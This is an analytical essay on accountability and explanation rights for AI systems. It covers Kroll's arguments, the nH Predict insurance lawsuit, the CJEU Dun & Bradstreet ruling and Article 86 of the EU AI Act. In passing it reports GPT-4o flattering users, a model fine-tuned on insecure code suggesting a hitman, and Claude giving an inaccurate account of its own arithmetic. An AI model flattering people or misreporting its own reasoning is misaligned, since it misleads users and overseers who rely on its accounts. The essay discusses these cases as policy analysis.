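Kroll mostly discusses systems with a definite job, such as scoring credit, choosing advertisements or advising on bail. A general-purpose language model may write a poem, check a contract and answer a question about chest pain. Its developers have aims, such as making it helpful, but helpfulness is much harder to test than the accuracy of an insurer's predicted claims.

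Kroll could reply that each use has its own purpose. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise discharge notes can compare 500 summaries with the originals and decide whether they are good enough. His argument then holds, but the relevant knowledge is split between the hospital and the model's developer. The hospital knows the purpose but may not know what data the model was trained on or when the developer will replace it. The developer knows those things but has never seen the hospital's notes.

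*Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) analyses this kind of divided responsibility. In a large decision system, some people set the goals, others turn them into criteria, and others apply the criteria to particular cases. Each group depends on explanations from the others. Strandburg, a law professor, concludes that information about a tool's design and use can serve many of the purposes that explanations have traditionally served. But if nobody can understand the model, it is harder to judge whether its criteria will suit unusual cases, and harder for data scientists and subject experts to work together.

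Testing can't cover every use of a general-purpose model either. Suppose a developer tries 10,000 typical requests and sees no serious failure. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing none is:

(1 − *p*)^10,000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the developer can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is lower than that. If users send 100 million requests a day, there could still be almost 30,000 serious failures daily. To get the limit down to one a day, the developer would have to test 300 million requests without a failure. This also assumes that the test requests resemble the real ones, and people who want to misuse a model will look for requests that don't.

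Kroll points out that aircraft are complex too, yet their makers can give strong guarantees of safety. Engineers start with a property that must always hold, for example that a pilot's control moves the right surface on the wing. They fit several actuators to move that surface, so that if one fails, another takes over. If each actuator fails on one flight in 1,000 and the failures are independent, three will fail together on one flight in a billion.

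The developer of a language model could similarly use a second model to check the first, but this would add less protection if both models failed on the same requests. Chang and colleagues' models often did, even when they had learned from different text. Aircraft engineers also know a good deal about why actuators fail, whereas Kroll himself writes that how to test machine-learning systems from the inside is "far from settled". The dispute over neurons suggests that it is still unsettled.

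A developer of a general-purpose model therefore has reasons and test results to show, as Kroll says, but these cover only a small part of what people will do with the model.

### Answerable without understanding

Kroll's argument is stronger as a claim about who must answer for a system. A company is answerable if it owes other people an account of its decisions and has to accept the consequences when that account is poor. It understands a model if it knows how the model produces its outputs. It can be answerable without this understanding, because it decided to release the model and could have tested it more, restricted its use or waited. Conversely, an independent researcher who works out a circuit in an open-weight model understands part of the model but doesn't have to answer for what it does.

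Doctors can't foresee every outcome of a treatment, and nobody can say exactly how a doctor's brain reaches a diagnosis. Kroll notes that we still hold doctors to a standard of care and punish those who fall below it.

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a similar case. The company has not established which of its changes caused the flattery, but it has disclosed enough about what it tested before release, and which warning it ignored, for outsiders to judge the decision to release it.

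Understanding affects how much blame a developer deserves. Earlier research had made the flattery foreseeable, so OpenAI's failure to test for it comes fairly close to malpractice as Kroll defines it. A developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 had much less reason to expect it to suggest hiring a hitman. Anyone who did the same now without checking for broader misbehaviour would have a far weaker excuse. The standard of care can rise as researchers publish such results, even if nobody yet knows the full mechanism.

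Kroll rejects the idea that the effects of software, like those of some kinds of pollution, are unforeseeable, because he thinks it excuses failures in advance. He goes too far when he writes that designers consider the behaviours of "any human artefact" while they build it. For example, nobody would have considered whether training a model on lists of numbers might make it prefer owls. He claims more cautiously that people can review, manage and constrain behaviour they didn't foresee. He also recommends asking outsiders, since activists and journalism scholars may have found it much easier than programmers to foresee fake news on social media.

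### The nH Predict case

UnitedHealth, a large US health insurer, offers Medicare Advantage plans, private plans within the public insurance programme for older people. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a program called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility after leaving hospital. In 2023 patients and the estates of deceased patients sued, alleging that the company had used the program in place of doctors to deny coverage.

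In *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, Cofone (2026), a law professor at Oxford, uses the case to argue that most opacity is a choice by the institution that benefits from it. He cites an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that managers had set staff a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's predictions, or about five hours on a 20-day stay. He writes that organisations often resist scrutiny by saying that a system is too complex or that its workings are proprietary.

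UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool" and states that only doctors deny coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's stay. They can approve a stay but not refuse it, and they pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors. The company argued that the documents the plaintiffs requested were irrelevant to their claims or too burdensome to produce, and said it had already handed over nearly 55,000 pages.

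On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered it to produce many of the documents. The order, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), covers these subjects among others:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth need not produce |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Documents on how nH Predict works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether its makers meant it to replace doctors' decisions | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
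| People | Names of those who designed, developed and approved it | Disciplinary records for all naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Records of the company's AI Review Board on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other AI tools |
| Money | Projected savings on care after hospital | The value and profits of its businesses |

This is very close to what Kroll recommends. The judge ordered the company to disclose what it wanted from the program, who approved it and how it supervised its use, but not the code. She limited the order this way because the surviving claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. To find out whether the company kept that promise, the court has to know who decided, which it can learn without anyone understanding how nH Predict arrives at a number.

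The case is weaker evidence that companies disguise secrecy as complexity. The objections in the order concern relevance, burden, scope and, for some personnel records, privilege. None is that nH Predict is too complex to explain, so the judge didn't have to assess that claim. Cofone is right that people could evaluate the program's effects without inspecting its workings. But the order won't show how hard the program would be for an expert to understand, because it excludes the material an expert would need.

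The published figures on those effects also need care. Cofone reports that, according to the lawsuit, about nine in ten appeals against nH Predict denials succeeded, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean fewer than 200 appeals and at most about 180 reversals. He infers that the system made errors on a large scale. It may have, but patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than most, so their success rate can't simply be applied to patients who didn't appeal. Reviewing a random sample of the files of those who didn't appeal would give a much better estimate.

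A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because naviHealth's staff and procedures arrived with nH Predict, the increase doesn't show how much the program contributed. The judge ordered the production of some documents going back to January 2017, which may help because they would show what else changed.

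The order did not decide whether nH Predict made the coverage decisions. On 1 September 2026 the federal district court in Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to amend its formal answer to the claims and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts.

### A refused phone contract

The plaintiffs in Minnesota had to sue over a contract to get documents about the program. In the European Union, people can sometimes demand an explanation directly, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing.

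*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that anything more was a trade secret. This explanation fails the specificity test because the firm could have told a customer with an excellent score the same thing.

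An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK was entitled to more information, but the authorities in Vienna refused to enforce the ruling. She went back to court, where an expert said the company should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

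On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the judgment, adds that a company may need to explain how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, and according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, neither is a complete description of every step. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. Austria's general rule that trade secrets override the right of access was unlawful.

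A company can satisfy part of this ruling with a model that nobody understands. To find out whether an address mattered, it can change the address and run the model again. If the model uses 20 facts about a customer, a computer can easily vary each fact and each of the 190 pairs. This method is much harder to apply to a language model that reads a two-page letter, because the letter has no fixed list of facts to vary.

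The words "actually applied" also rule out explanations that are merely plausible. When Claude described how it had added 36 and 59, it gave the method taught in schools, not the one it had used. If a lender gave an applicant a language model's own account of why it had refused the loan, that explanation could easily be wrong in the same way.

Besides citing trade secrets, companies often argue that people would game a system if they knew how it worked. Cofone replies that this is a danger only if people can change what the system measures, can do so easily, and don't become better candidates by doing it. A history of paying bills on time fails the last condition, because someone who improves it is a better risk. Clothing, Kroll's example, meets all three, but Kroll would reject a model that relied on clothing anyway. A strong argument that people would game a model may therefore be a sign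 that it measures the wrong thing.

### Article 86

*Article 86* of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask for an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services.

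The explanation must cover the role of the AI system in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's right, this one doesn't require the decision to be based solely on automated processing, so an organisation can't avoid it by having an employee approve each result. The right applies to the organisation that uses the system, which may not be the one that developed it. A bank that doesn't know how its supplier's model calculates a score could still explain that its staff refuse most applicants below a certain score.

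Article 86's starting date is not entirely clear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus changed parts of the timetable a few days earlier. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for high-risk systems under Annex III. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the general date of 2 August 2026 still stands and that the new law postpones only certain obligations. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, so the right formally already applies. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in those sections, so people may not be able to use the right in practice until December 2027.

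### Who needs the explanation

Kroll thinks a right to individual explanations is the wrong remedy. Explanations may be "just-so" stories, and people tend to believe a machine's answer, so a plausible explanation for a wrong answer can make things worse. Individual explanations also don't reveal how a system treats groups. He would rather have policies that make organisations state their assumptions, design choices and reasons for thinking a system adequate. The legal scholars Talia Gillis and Josh Simons, whom Strandburg quotes, similarly want institutions to justify their choices "not to individuals, but to empowered regulators" or other public bodies.

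The health-care software that predicted cost supports Kroll's objection about groups. Every patient could have received an accurate explanation, such as "your expected costs are below the threshold", without learning that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues found this by comparing almost 50,000 people.

Other legal scholars defend individual explanations. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that the GDPR's right to meaningful information amounts to a right to explanation, and that the information must at least enable people to use their other rights. The Court of Justice similarly said that the right is meant to let people understand and challenge a decision. An audit of a million scores may show that a company treats groups fairly and still miss that it has the wrong address for CK. She is the person most likely to notice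 such an error, but only if she knows the company used her address.

Kroll doesn't object to individual review itself. He cites US and European laws that let people check and correct the data behind a decision, and writes that explaining a design and explaining its outputs can support each other. His argument gives much more reason not to rely on individual review than to deny people a right to it. If the figures in the UnitedHealth lawsuit are correct, fewer than 1 in 500 patients appealed, though those who did usually won. Better explanations might have persuaded more patients to appeal, but a regulator could have checked a sample of the denials without waiting for complaints.
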